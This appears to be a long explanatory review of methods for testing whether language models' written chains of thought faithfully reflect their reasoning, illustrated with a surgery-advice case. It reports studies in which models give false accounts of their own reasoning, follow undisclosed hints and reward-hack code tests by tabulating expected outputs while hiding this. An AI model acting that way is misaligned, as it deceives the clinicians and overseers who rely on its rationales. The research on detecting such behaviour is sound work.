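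In the first test, they cut each chain after every sentence, starting with no text, and asked for an answer each time. They plotted how often the answer matched the one from the full chain and used the area above the curve as the score. The score is 0 if the model gives the same answer wherever the chain stops. If the system in the surgery case gives its final advice in 60% of runs with no written steps, and that share rises evenly to 100% as the steps are restored, the average match is 80% and the score is 0.20.

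In the second test, another language model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. The answer clearly depended on the text in one example, where 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. Multiplying the two gives the correct answer, 7.2%. After the other model changed the 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

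| Questions | Score when cut short | Score when corrupted | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra problems, but to fewer than 10% of the questions in three school science sets. How often the chain changed the answer was only loosely related to how much it improved accuracy. On the logic questions, for example, it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

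Corruption produced a higher score than deletion in all eight sets, probably because a model can often work out a missing step from the question, whereas a mistake pushes it towards a different answer. Deletion tests whether the model needs a step, while corruption tests whether it will follow the step even when it is wrong. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that a model changed its answer much more often after corruption if it had first broken the question into smaller ones, and treated this as a sign of greater faithfulness. In decision support, however, a doctor who wants the written steps to matter would still prefer a system that catches a mistyped age to one that carries it through to the recommendation.

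Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a chain might improve answers regardless of its meaning. The extra text might let the model do more computation before answering, so they replaced the chain with strings of dots of various lengths, but accuracy did not improve. The wording might also encode information that only the model can use, so they had another model paraphrase the chain, and accuracy stayed about the same. The benefit seems to have come from what the sentences meant, at least for this model.

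### Errors that a model corrects silently

When a corrupted step leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the chain, or it may have corrected the mistake. In Lanham and colleagues' test, the model wrote the rest of the chain itself, so it could have made the correction there. If it wrote "the figure should be 24%" and continued from that figure, the chain would be a good account of how it recovered.

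In silent correction, the model writes an error and then continues as if it had written the correct step. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a chain of thought gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 cm when it should be 13 cm, and a later step adds 13 to the other two sides without comment. Similarly, a model advising on surgery might give a 72-year-old patient's age as 92 and then quote the risk for a 72-year-old. Anyone who followed the written steps would reach a different result from the model's.

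In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how models recover from errors in their chains of thought. They distinguished faithful recoveries from unfaithful ones, in which the model reached the right answer despite invalid reasoning text. Models recovered more often when the error was obvious and when the context held more evidence for the correct answer. These factors had diverging effects on the two kinds of recovery, which Yee and colleagues take as a sign that different mechanisms produce them. If so, training might reduce unfaithful recoveries without making models worse at catching mistakes.

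It is less clear how often silent correction happens when nobody has tampered with the text. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports in an appendix no evidence of it beyond cases that probably arose because the models had seen the test problems in training, although Barez and colleagues cite the paper as having documented it.

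Arcuschin and colleagues found that, on hard mathematics problems, models sometimes reached a correct answer through a plainly illogical step and presented the result as proved. When asked about that step in a separate run, the same model classified it as illogical. They also asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions in which "yes" to one implies "no" to the other. In 198 of 200 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, and gave their hemispheres as the reason. With the places swapped, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs, and in one of them argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself in this way on 13.5% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so on 0.04%. The models seem to have fitted their arguments to a preferred answer, although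 Arcuschin and colleagues allow that rewording a question may also change which facts a model recalls.

A doctor can spot a silent correction without access to the model, because the written steps contradict one another. The advice may still be right, but the doctor can't check it by following the steps.

### Odd edits and redundant steps

All these tests can mislead because the edited chain may be one the model would never write. If the tester deletes the step about anaesthetic risk, the last step still refers to "the extra risk", but nothing explains what that is. The model may change its advice because the passage is incoherent, and the tester will wrongly attribute the change to the deleted step. Lanham and colleagues found that even dots slightly reduced accuracy on some tasks when the strings grew long, and suggest that this was because such text was too unlike the training data. Zaman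 and Srivastava similarly found repeated dots less reliable, so they used only one set in their tests.

Cutting the chain short avoids some of the trouble, because everything before the cut is the model's own writing. *LIFT* (2025) uses this as a check on a method that rewrites steps. It scores step i by the drop in the log-probability of the answer when that step and all later ones are removed:

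score of step i = log p(answer | question, all steps) − log p(answer | question, steps before i)

The cost is precision. A high score means that something from step i onwards mattered, and the tester cannot tell which step it was.

Another remedy is resampling. The tester keeps the chain up to the step in question, has the model write that step and continue to an answer many times, and compares the answers that follow different versions of the step. If 85% of the continuations that cite anaesthetic risk end in advice against surgery, but only 40% of the others do, the step probably matters. The text is much less likely to be odd because the model writes all of it. But the tester doesn't control which continuations mention the risk, and whatever led the model to mention it may also have affected the advice.

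Redundancy, the second main difficulty, also limits resampling. Suppose two steps both convey that the patient's age makes surgery dangerous. The system advises against surgery in 90% of runs with both steps in place, 88% with either one deleted, and 50% with both deleted. A tester who deletes one step at a time would see a drop of only 2 percentage points each time and conclude that neither step matters much, even though deleting both produces a drop of 40. The record also gives the patient's age, so the model might recover the point even without either step. And when a tester deletes a step and resamples, the model may write the same thing again one sentence later. The tester can discard those runs, but the remaining runs are then not typical of the model.

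A test that finds no effect is weaker evidence than one that finds an effect. It shows that the model could do without the step, but the model may still have used it.

Resampling is expensive as well, and it answers a question about the chains that a model tends to write. A doctor has one particular chain on the screen. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a cheaper method for that case. They split the prompt and the output into units such as sentences, remove one unit at a time, and record how the removal changes the log-probability of each later unit, with its wording held fixed. They then fit a simple additive model:

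log-probability of a unit ≈ baseline + sum of the importance scores of the earlier units still present

The resulting grid gives the influence of every unit on every later one. In the surgery case, it might show that the sentence about age strongly supports the sentence about anaesthetic risk, which supports the advice. A test that measures only effects on the final answer would miss the first link. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units, and the tester needs the model's probabilities but not its activations.

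Wei and colleagues tested how well their scores predicted a model's behaviour as units were removed, and compared them with the scores from two other methods on four open models and five sets of questions. On school mathematics problems, their method did up to 15–30% better, depending on the model, than an earlier one that hides a sentence at a time, and up to 70–165% better than asking a language model which steps mattered. The poor result for asking matters because a busy user would try that first.

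The comparison itself removes text, so it can't show that the scores are free of the distortions that removal causes. The additive model also can't represent redundancy, where either of two steps would have been enough. Wei and colleagues tried removing pairs of units too, and mention that models with "and" and "or" rules could replace the additive one.

### Whether information reaches the answer through the text

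Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, apply a similar distinction between direct and indirect effects to the whole prompt instead of a single hint. In the surgery case the prompt P is the patient's record with the doctor's question, C is the chain of thought and A is the advice. Jia and colleagues call a chain faithful if everything that matters travels from P through C to A, and none of it goes straight from P to A. They divide this into three conditions:

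- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the chain alone should leave little doubt about the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. This is the information that the prompt would still give about the answer to someone who already had the chain.
- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C, so changing the chain changes the answer.

To estimate sufficiency, they give the chain to a separate reference model and calculate the entropy of its predictions. For the other two they intervene on attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text as it writes. Blocking attention from the answer to the prompt gives p(A | C), the model's probabilities when it must rely on the chain. Blocking attention from the answer to the chain gives p(A | P). They compare each with the normal probabilities, p(A | P, C), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

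direct effect = Σ p(a | P, C) × log [p(a | P, C) ÷ p(a | C)]

necessity = Σ p(a | P, C) × log [p(a | P, C) ÷ p(a | P)]

The sums run over the possible answers. With base-2 logarithms, the results are in bits, and the entropy of a choice between two options can't exceed 1 bit. A low direct effect counts as evidence of completeness, and a high necessity score counts as evidence that the model used the chain. Two invented systems that each advise against surgery with a probability of 90% show how the measures behave.

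| | System that hardly uses its chain | System that relies on its chain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of advising against surgery, normally | 90% | 90% |
| With the record hidden from the answer | 60% | 88% |
| With the chain hidden from the answer | 85% | 40% |
| Reference model's prediction from the chain alone | 70% | 95% |
| Entropy (lower is better) | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Direct effect (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.003 |
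| Necessity (higher is better) | 0.02 | 0.79 |

For example, the direct effect for the first system is 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.33. Hiding the record changes the system's advice a lot, while hiding the chain barely affects it.

Jia and colleagues also propose a version based on gradients. For each piece of text, they measure how sharply the model's score for its answer responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent that piece. They then calculate the prompt's and the chain's shares of the total sensitivity. If the sensitivities add up to 60 for the record, 30 for the chain and 10 for the answer's own text, the direct effect is 60% and the necessity score is 30%. This version requires access to the model's weights. Because it adds up sensitivities over pieces of text, a longer chain tends to score higher, other things being equal.

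Jia and colleagues tested the measures on two open models, using science questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the divergence measure of necessity ranked them in the reverse order. This may be because a chain that openly repeats a hint contains something the model can also read in the prompt, so hiding the chain changes little. The direct-effect measure based on divergence was also erratic when the model was almost certain of its answer. They therefore rely mainly on the gradient version. The evidence for it is weak, because a useless measure would still rank two models correctly half the time.

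In one of Jia and colleagues' training experiments, a small Gemma 3 model practised arithmetic and was rewarded for correct answers. It was given a hint, supposedly a professor's guess, that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to copy the hint even when it was wrong, and seldom mentioned it. In the most successful alternative, only the chain of thought contributes directly to updating the model's weights. The hint's value then appeared in the chain far more often, and the model did better on questions with a wrong hint. Counting the chains that contain the hint's value is a crude test, since a correct calculation will often arrive at the same number. Jia and colleagues therefore also changed the hint separately in the prompt and in the chain. Under ordinary training, the version in the prompt increasingly controlled the answer. After the modified training,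 the version in the chain had at least about as much influence as the one in the prompt.

In a second experiment, models repaired faulty programs and were rewarded for passing a set of tests they could see. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, so they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the chain of thought almost never revealed the table. After the modified training it usually did, but the models still cheated. In a third experiment, a model was trained on mathematics with the modified training and no hints, then given wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a conventionally trained model. Its chain of thought continued to show their influence, whereas the conventional model's showed it less and less as training went on. The method makes shortcuts easier to see but doesn't remove them, which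 would still be useful to a hospital if somebody reads the chains. All the models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, so it is an open question whether the method works on the much larger ones that hospitals are likely to use.

The framework tests whether information passes through the text but not whether the text names the source of that information, and this gap matters for doctors. If a colleague's note affects the answer only through the sentences it prompts about anaesthetic risk, the chain could satisfy all three conditions without mentioning the colleague. A chain consisting only of the words "surgery is unwise" might satisfy them too. Both chains would fail the completeness criterion in the position paper by Barez and colleagues, so completeness in this framework is a weaker requirement.

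Blocking attention is also an imperfect test of the words themselves. The model computed the chain's activations while it still had access to the record, so they may contain facts from the record that the sentences leave out. The entropy measure avoids this problem because the reference model receives only the words.

### Whether each step supports the next

A chain can affect the answer even if its steps don't follow from one another. Two measures from 2026 therefore assess the steps within the chain, but they estimate quite different things.

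Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) designed *FACT-E* to address the tendency of language models to approve of their own reasoning when asked to grade it. They split a chain of reasoning at some point, keep the first part, and have the model write a second continuation with a deliberate error in it. In one example, about a right triangle, the original continuation correctly finds the longest side first, while the altered one puts the wrong side into the sine formula. The model then judges which continuation follows better from the shared beginning. Because it wrote both in the same style, its bias toward its own writing should cancel out. The faithfulness score is the share of these comparisons in which the model prefers the original. Sun and colleagues multiply this score by the model's confidence that the chain leads to the correct answer. If the model prefers the original in 8 comparisons out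 of 10 and its confidence is 0.9, the result is 0.72.

Choosing chains by this score gave better results on two sets of mathematics problems and one of common-sense questions, and the score also detected chains with planted flaws. But it measures soundness, meaning whether the reasoning is good. If a system would advise against surgery whatever reasoning it wrote, a flawless textbook argument against surgery would still score well, even though the system never used it.

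Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare what a chain appears to rely on with what the model relies on. A strong language model first maps the chain, and lists for each step the earlier steps that logically support it. Liu and colleagues then measure how much the model's probabilities for that step depend on its listed supports and how much on other earlier steps:

unfaithfulness = dependence on other steps ÷ total dependence on earlier steps

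Suppose the final advice in the surgery case cites only the step on anaesthetic risk. If the model's probabilities for that advice depend on the cited step by 0.6 bits and on an earlier remark about the patient's postcode by 0.2 bits, the unfaithfulness of the advice is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25%. A related measure, inefficiency, is the share of all dependence that belongs to steps that don't support the answer, either directly or through other steps.

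To test whether the measure detects hidden influences, Liu and colleagues told models that an expert had endorsed a particular answer and instructed them not to acknowledge this. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the unfaithfulness of the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set, while the score for the whole chain did not rise. When the hidden information was an outline of the intermediate goals, the score for the whole chain rose instead. The measure therefore partly indicates where the influence enters, but the changes are small, and a hospital would struggle to conclude much from a single rationale's score. The measure also takes the question as given at every step, so it detects a direct route from prompt to answer only through the model's reduced reliance on the chain.

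Across all the models and question sets, high unfaithfulness was associated with lower model certainty, but it had no consistent link with whether the answer was correct.

Liu and colleagues then tried to lower these scores through training, with modest results. On the first set of mathematics problems, a smaller Qwen3 model scored 17.3% before training and 19.8% after standard training. With the best of the new methods, it scored 18.3%, still higher than before training. On the harder set, the same method reduced the score from 22.1% to 20.9%. Accuracy did not fall on either set.

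### Why steps matter more on hard problems

A language model performs a fixed number of layers of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces. If a problem takes more sequential steps than those layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, but otherwise it can compute the answer before writing the first sentence. Korbak (2025), in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, uses this argument to explain why developers can learn something from reading chains of thought, since a model can hardly avoid reasoning in text on difficult tasks.

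The results from 2023 fit this account. The model answered 96% of the easier science questions correctly without a chain, and its chains had almost no effect on those questions. It solved only 28% of the algebra problems without a chain, and its chains mattered most on those problems. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their written steps than smaller ones on most tasks, and that models relied less on them for easier addition problems, so difficulty depends on the model as well as the question.

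But even on hard problems, the written steps may not show how the model reached its answer. The illogical leaps that Arcuschin and colleagues found came from some of the hardest problems they used. A model that can't derive an answer may still recall or guess it, then write something that looks like a derivation.

In a decision-support system, the written steps are therefore most likely to be idle in routine cases, which make up most of a doctor's work. An idle step can still be true, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, but deleting or corrupting it can't confirm that. The tester has to use counterfactual cases or look for the cause in the activations.

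OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models solve more problems without written reasoning as their basic training improves. A hospital that has tested its system's chains of thought should therefore repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, and include ordinary cases as well as difficult ones.

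## Testing a rationale against the model's internal activity

A tester who can read and change a model's activations can look for the cause of a recommendation and compare it with the cause stated in the rationale.

### What tracing has shown

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses circuit tracing to test rationales from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, against the model's internal activity. Circuit tracing breaks the activations into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and then graphs how strongly the features influence one another and the answer.

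In one example, the model added 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, some features worked like a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying, as taught in school. Barez and colleagues list this among the failures of chain of thought, but the model gave the description after the answer, so it was a post-hoc explanation. The example shows that the model misdescribed its own method, but it is not evidence about whether written steps affect an answer.

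The other example does involve a chain of thought. The prompt gave a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that used a cosine of 0.8 to reach 4, but the graph showed that it had started from 4 and picked 0.8 because that value would lead there. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary, adds that without the hint the model wrote that it had used a calculator, when the graph showed that it had guessed. A hint test could have caught the first false account but not the second, because the second prompt contained no hint.

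These are single examples from one model, so they establish that such mismatches happen but not how often.

Barez and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the many components that work at once inside a language model. A model asked for 24 ÷ 3 may write out a long division while some components retrieve a memorised answer, others identify 24 as a multiple of eight and others calculate the result. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a module in Llama 3.1 8B that adds by manipulating numbers laid out on circles, which is unlike any step a person would write down. In the surgery case, a sentence about anaesthetic risk might describe only the route through the model that connects the patient's age with surgical risk, while a second route matches the record to similar patients in the training data and a third responds to the tone of the referral letter.

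Barez and colleagues conclude that a single step-by-step explanation can capture at most one of the many routes a model uses in parallel, though they acknowledge that most of the evidence on parallel routes comes from smaller models. Their conclusion seems too strong, because a paragraph can list several factors and roughly how much each one mattered, and their definition of faithfulness requires only the important ones. The greater obstacle may be that models are not ordinarily trained to report which routes they used.

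### Copying a signal from one run to another

A traced graph is a hypothesis about causes, and activation patching tests it by experiment. Suppose the rationale in the surgery case names age as the main factor, and the tester thinks a certain group of activations encodes the patient's age.

1. Run the model on the real record, with the patient aged 72, and save the activations. The model advises against surgery with a probability of 80%.
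2. Run it on a counterfactual case that differs only in giving the age as 52, and save those activations too. The probability is 20%.
3. Run the 72-year-old's record again, but replace the suspected age signal with the one saved from the 52-year-old's run. The later layers carry on from this mixture as usual.
4. See how far the advice moves towards the 52-year-old's.

share of the effect carried = (original − patched) ÷ (original − counterfactual)

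If the probability falls from 80% to 30%, the signal carries (80 − 30) ÷ (80 − 20), or 83%, of the effect of age. The tester should also copy the signal in the other direction, and run a control that copies it from a different 72-year-old. The control shows whether copying by itself disturbs the model.

| Run | Signal carries the effect of age | Signal does not carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 72, unaltered | 80% | 80% |
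| Aged 52, unaltered | 20% | 20% |
| Aged 72, with the signal from the 52-year-old's run | 30% | 77% |
| Aged 52, with the signal from the 72-year-old's run | 70% | 22% |
| Aged 72, with the signal from another 72-year-old's run | 79% | 79% |

The results in the middle column support the claim that "age drove this". The results in the last column show only that the tester picked the wrong signal, since changing the age in the record still changed the advice. The claim would be doubtful if the second run had also come out near 80% and the record contained no other clue to the patient's age.

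The first two runs are an ordinary counterfactual test, which shows whether age matters. Patching can also test how age affects the advice. The rationale in Barez's example claims that age raised the estimated risk, which then counted against surgery. To check this, the tester copies in the 52-year-old's age signal but holds the risk signal at its value for the 72-year-old. If the advice against surgery stays at 75%, only (80 − 75) ÷ 60, or 8%, of the effect bypasses the risk estimate, which supports the rationale. If the advice falls to 30% anyway, age works in some other way, and the rationale is right that age mattered but wrong about the role of risk.

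The tester also has to know what the signal represents. Barez warns that a neuron that responds to "patient age 72" might detect age, risk factors in general, or any number above 50. The tester can distinguish age from risk by comparing a young patient who has many risk factors with a healthy old one. If the signal is strong for the first and weak for the second, it represents risk, and calling it age in an explanation would mislead the doctor. Some components respond only to a combination, such as patients who are both elderly and at high risk, so the tester needs cases with each property alone and with both.

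Redundancy is a problem here, as it is with the steps of a chain of thought. When a tester blocks one route to a conclusion, another may take over, which researchers call the Hydra effect. The tester then has to change several signals together, so the number of runs needed grows quickly.

### A concept can be present without causing the answer

The concept of age is easy to find in the activations of a model that has just read a patient's age. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) measures how little such a finding proves. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active concepts from a dictionary of thousands.

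They had a model answer each question twice, once directly and once after a chain of thought, and kept the questions on which the two answers agreed. They then listed the concepts active at the point of answering in each run. Between a third and three-quarters of the concepts in the direct run also appeared in the other. Finally, they removed these shared concepts from the direct run and measured the effect:

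causal score = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal

Five open models took the test on four sets of questions. These are the average drops in percentage points across the layers of each model:

| Model | Logic (LogiQA) | Science and common knowledge (OpenbookQA) | Easier school science (ARC-Easy) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 | 27.5 | 37.1 | 3.7 |
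| Gemma-2-2B | 19.7 | 28.2 | 47.9 | 12.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.6 | 59.7 | 81.0 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.2 | 58.9 | 79.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2 | 79.8 | 92.4 | 16.9 |

Overlap between the two runs hardly predicted these drops. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.91 out of 1 for overlap on the logic questions, yet removing the shared concepts lowered the probability of its answer by only 14.5 points. Across the models, a case with above-average overlap had an above-average causal score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A tester who finds the same concepts behind the rationale and the answer therefore learns almost nothing about whether those concepts produced the answer.

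The controls mostly support the causal score. Removing an equal number of concepts that were active in only one run had a much smaller effect, as did removing other concepts of the same total strength. Excluding concepts linked to the answer letters A to D made no real difference. But for some models, much of the effect came from concepts that appear in nearly every multiple-choice question. When these concepts were excluded, the effect on the logic questions fell to 30% of its original size for Llama-3.1-8B but did not shrink for the Qwen3 models.

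It is less clear whether a high score means that the chain of thought is faithful, which is what Wang and colleagues propose. Scores are highest on easier school science questions, the same set on which Lanham and colleagues found that the written steps had almost no influence. These results are compatible because a model that can answer an easy question immediately will use much the same concepts with or without a chain of thought. Removing those concepts will ruin the direct answer even if the chain had no influence on the model's answer. Scores are also hard to compare across sets of questions. The probability of an answer cannot fall below zero, so it has less room to fall when the model is unsure from the start, as it may be when answering a mathematics problem directly. The test shows that a direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after the chain of thought. To find out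 whether the written steps contributed anything, the tester still has to change them.

Wang and colleagues put the shared concepts into words and found that some that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning, while some of the written reasoning matched none of the strongest concepts. In the surgery case, the same mismatch would mean that the advice depended on age while the written reasoning discussed recovery times.

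### Detecting unfaithfulness from internal states

Testing every rationale by experiment would be slow, so some researchers train a detector to recognise unfaithful ones from the model's activations. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) describes the most detailed attempt, called VERITAS. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words each activation makes the model more likely to produce later. VERITAS applies the lens at every layer and in five successive phases of a chain of thought, then picks out the words that best separate faithful from unfaithful chains on the same question. A simple classifier then judges whether a chain is faithful from which of these words appear, where they appear and how they change.

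The test data came from BonaFide and FaithCoT-Bench. BonaFide has 1,016 chains of thought in which a model followed a misleading hint, and 87.5% of them do not disclose this. FaithCoT-Bench has 1,304 expert-labelled chains covering algebra, logic, common misconceptions and biomedicine. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the share of faithful chains and the share of unfaithful chains that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Labelling every chain unfaithful also scores 0.5, although it would be correct for 87.5% of the chains in BonaFide.

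| Data | VERITAS with Qwen3-4B | VERITAS with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (hints) | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| Algebra | 0.765 | 0.720 |
| Logic | 0.719 | 0.688 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.768 | 0.773 |
| Biomedicine | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| Average | 0.749 | 0.737 |

The best rival methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644. Small language models that judged only the text averaged about 0.58 and 0.50, though a stronger model might do better.

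The weakest results are in biomedicine, the subject closest to the surgery case. Suppose a hospital checks 100 rationales, 40 of them unfaithful, with a detector that correctly classifies 64% of the faithful ones and 64% of the unfaithful ones. It would catch about 26 of the 40 unfaithful rationales but wrongly flag about 22 of the 60 faithful ones, and a doctor would soon stop paying attention to the flags.

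A detector trained on one subject and applied to another kept 88–90% of its balanced accuracy. This loss is larger than it sounds because guessing scores 0.5. A fall from 0.72 to 0.65 removes about a third of the detector's advantage over chance.

A more basic problem is that VERITAS uses activations recorded from finished text. Ten models wrote the chains in BonaFide and four wrote those in FaithCoT-Bench. Wang, He and colleagues then fed these texts to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and recorded both models' activations. Llama-3.1-8B had written some of the FaithCoT-Bench texts, but otherwise the activations came from a model that read the rationale, not the one that produced the answer, so they cannot show what the original model computed and left out. The labels in BonaFide also depend on whether the text discloses use of the hint, which anyone can check by reading it. VERITAS may therefore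 have learned which activations unfaithful text tends to produce in another model. That could be useful for screening, but it isn't evidence of what caused any particular answer. A fairer test would use activations saved while the model wrote its own rationale, with labels from interventions on that same model.

### Asking a second model what the activations mean

A tester can ask an activation decoder a question such as "Is the model considering the patient's age?", which could remove the need to choose signals and dictionaries.

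LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, set the pattern for training a decoder to answer questions about a model's activations. A commercial language model writes prompts with a known property, such as an instruction to reply as Harry Potter, along with questions and answers about them, such as which persona the model is adopting. The trainer gives each prompt to the target model and saves the activations, then adjusts a copy of the target model until it answers correctly when given the activations in place of the prompt. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) questions how well a decoder trained this way copes with activations unlike those in its training data. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that LatentQA could not be reproduced from its released code and trained model.

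Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, had more success with the same training data. They added yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the decoder must predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it receives. This gave about a million examples. They inserted each activation v at a placeholder in the decoder's prompt, scaled to match the size of the decoder's own activation h at that point:

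new activation = h + ‖h‖ × (v ÷ ‖v‖)

They trained decoders for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, and tested them on models with a planted secret. One test used models that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The decoder named the word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. The decoders matched or beat the best available method on three of the four tasks.

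A decoder can pass many tests by reconstructing the input text from the activations and answering from that, without reading anything the model has concluded. This shortcut is known as text inversion. For example, if a decoder recovers a record with a 72-year-old patient and a recommendation against surgery, it can guess that age was the reason. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised this concern and proposed a check, which Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt. They trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the decoder activations from a prompt containing only a person's name and asked for details such as that person's favourite food. The decoders for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained model, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The decoders retrieve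 some information that isn't in the text, but much too rarely for a doctor to depend on their answers.

Predictive Concept Decoders are designed to keep answers tied to the activations by limiting the decoder's input to a few concepts, 16 in the version Barez describes. An encoder produces these concepts by compressing the activations. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) explains that the encoder and decoder are first trained on unlabeled web text cut into three consecutive segments, with the decoder predicting the last segment from the concepts. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes the later stage, in which the decoder is trained to answer users' questions. An auditor can then trace an answer back to the concepts behind it. Barez objects that a flat list of concepts omits the relations between them. In the surgery case, the list might contain age and surgical risk but would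 not show that age raised the risk.

Work from 2026 has mostly exposed and reduced the decoders' errors. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026) found that the LatentQA data encouraged vague answers and guesses. They replaced it with questions about what a model would write next in a chain of thought, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. Together with smaller changes, such as reading several layers at once, this raised the score on their own set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. However, they write that the decoders still "hallucinate frequently", and that in many settings one could learn as much by reading the chain of thought.

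In their tests, decoders based on Qwen models tended to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the correct answer. On one task this gave 50% accuracy, although the decoder's probabilities for "yes" and "no" separated the cases fairly well. A doctor who asked whether the system had used the patient's postcode might get a reassuring "no" because of this bias. A partial remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but produced an answer in only 19.4% of cases.

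Agreement does not rule out every error, because a decoder that always infers "age" from the reconstructed record will give the same answer ten times out of ten. Training can also leave blind spots for particular concepts, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes in a comparison of decoders that differed only in which version of Qwen3-8B supplied their training activations. Barez argues that users can calibrate their trust in a decoder because its trainers know which properties it learned to detect. The error rates suggest that this knowledge is not enough, and that each decoder needs testing on the kind of case doctors will use it for.

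A decoder can give a plausible but false answer because it is a language model that produces likely text. Its training also rewards correct descriptions of what the activations contain, without checking whether that content caused the output. Karvonen and colleagues add that their decoders never learned to express uncertainty, so they usually answer even with little evidence. Barez suggests injecting an unrelated concept into the activations and checking whether the explanation mentions it. This would catch a decoder whose answers don't depend on the activations, but a decoder that passes could still cite a concept that was present but didn't cause the output. An answer such as "age raised the risk estimate" is best treated as a hypothesis to test by patching, even when it is a reply to an expert's question.

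### Cost, side effects and the problem of single tokens

Fine-grained experiments need many runs. Language models process text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. A 500-token record in a 36-layer model has 18,000 places to patch, not counting combinations. Barez and colleagues note that the faster methods, including activation decoders, give coarse or only correlational results. The September 2026 test is an exception, since one measurement takes about 15 seconds on a single graphics processor, but it needs a sparse autoencoder already trained for the model. All these methods require access to the activations, so a hospital that rents a closed model would depend on its supplier or an outside auditor.

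An intervention can also change more than the tester intended. The activations that encode age may also encode some information about kidney function or drug dose, and changing that information may shift the advice. A patched run can also combine signals that never occur together in practice, such as an age of 52 and twenty years of retirement. The model's response to such a combination may be poor evidence of how it treats real patients. The control run in the patching example detects disruption caused by copying in general, but not disruption caused by the particular value copied.

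Most methods examine one token at a time, but a step in a chain of thought is a phrase or a sentence. "The extra risk outweighs the benefit" has several tokens, and the comparison it expresses may not be represented at any single one. Patching is also difficult when two records differ in length, because their tokens no longer line up. Decoders also perform worse when given only one token's activation. On one task, Bauer and colleagues asked the original Activation Oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last token's activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50.

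### Training a cheaper verifier

To avoid repeating these demanding experiments for every rationale, Barez and colleagues propose running them once and training a verifier on the results. For each prompt, researchers would pair a chain of thought that interventions have shown the model used with an equally plausible one containing steps that did not contribute to the answer. The verifier would learn to tell them apart and could then screen new rationales from their text alone. Barez and colleagues would measure its accuracy on prompts left out of the training, but they leave open whether it would learn anything meaningful.

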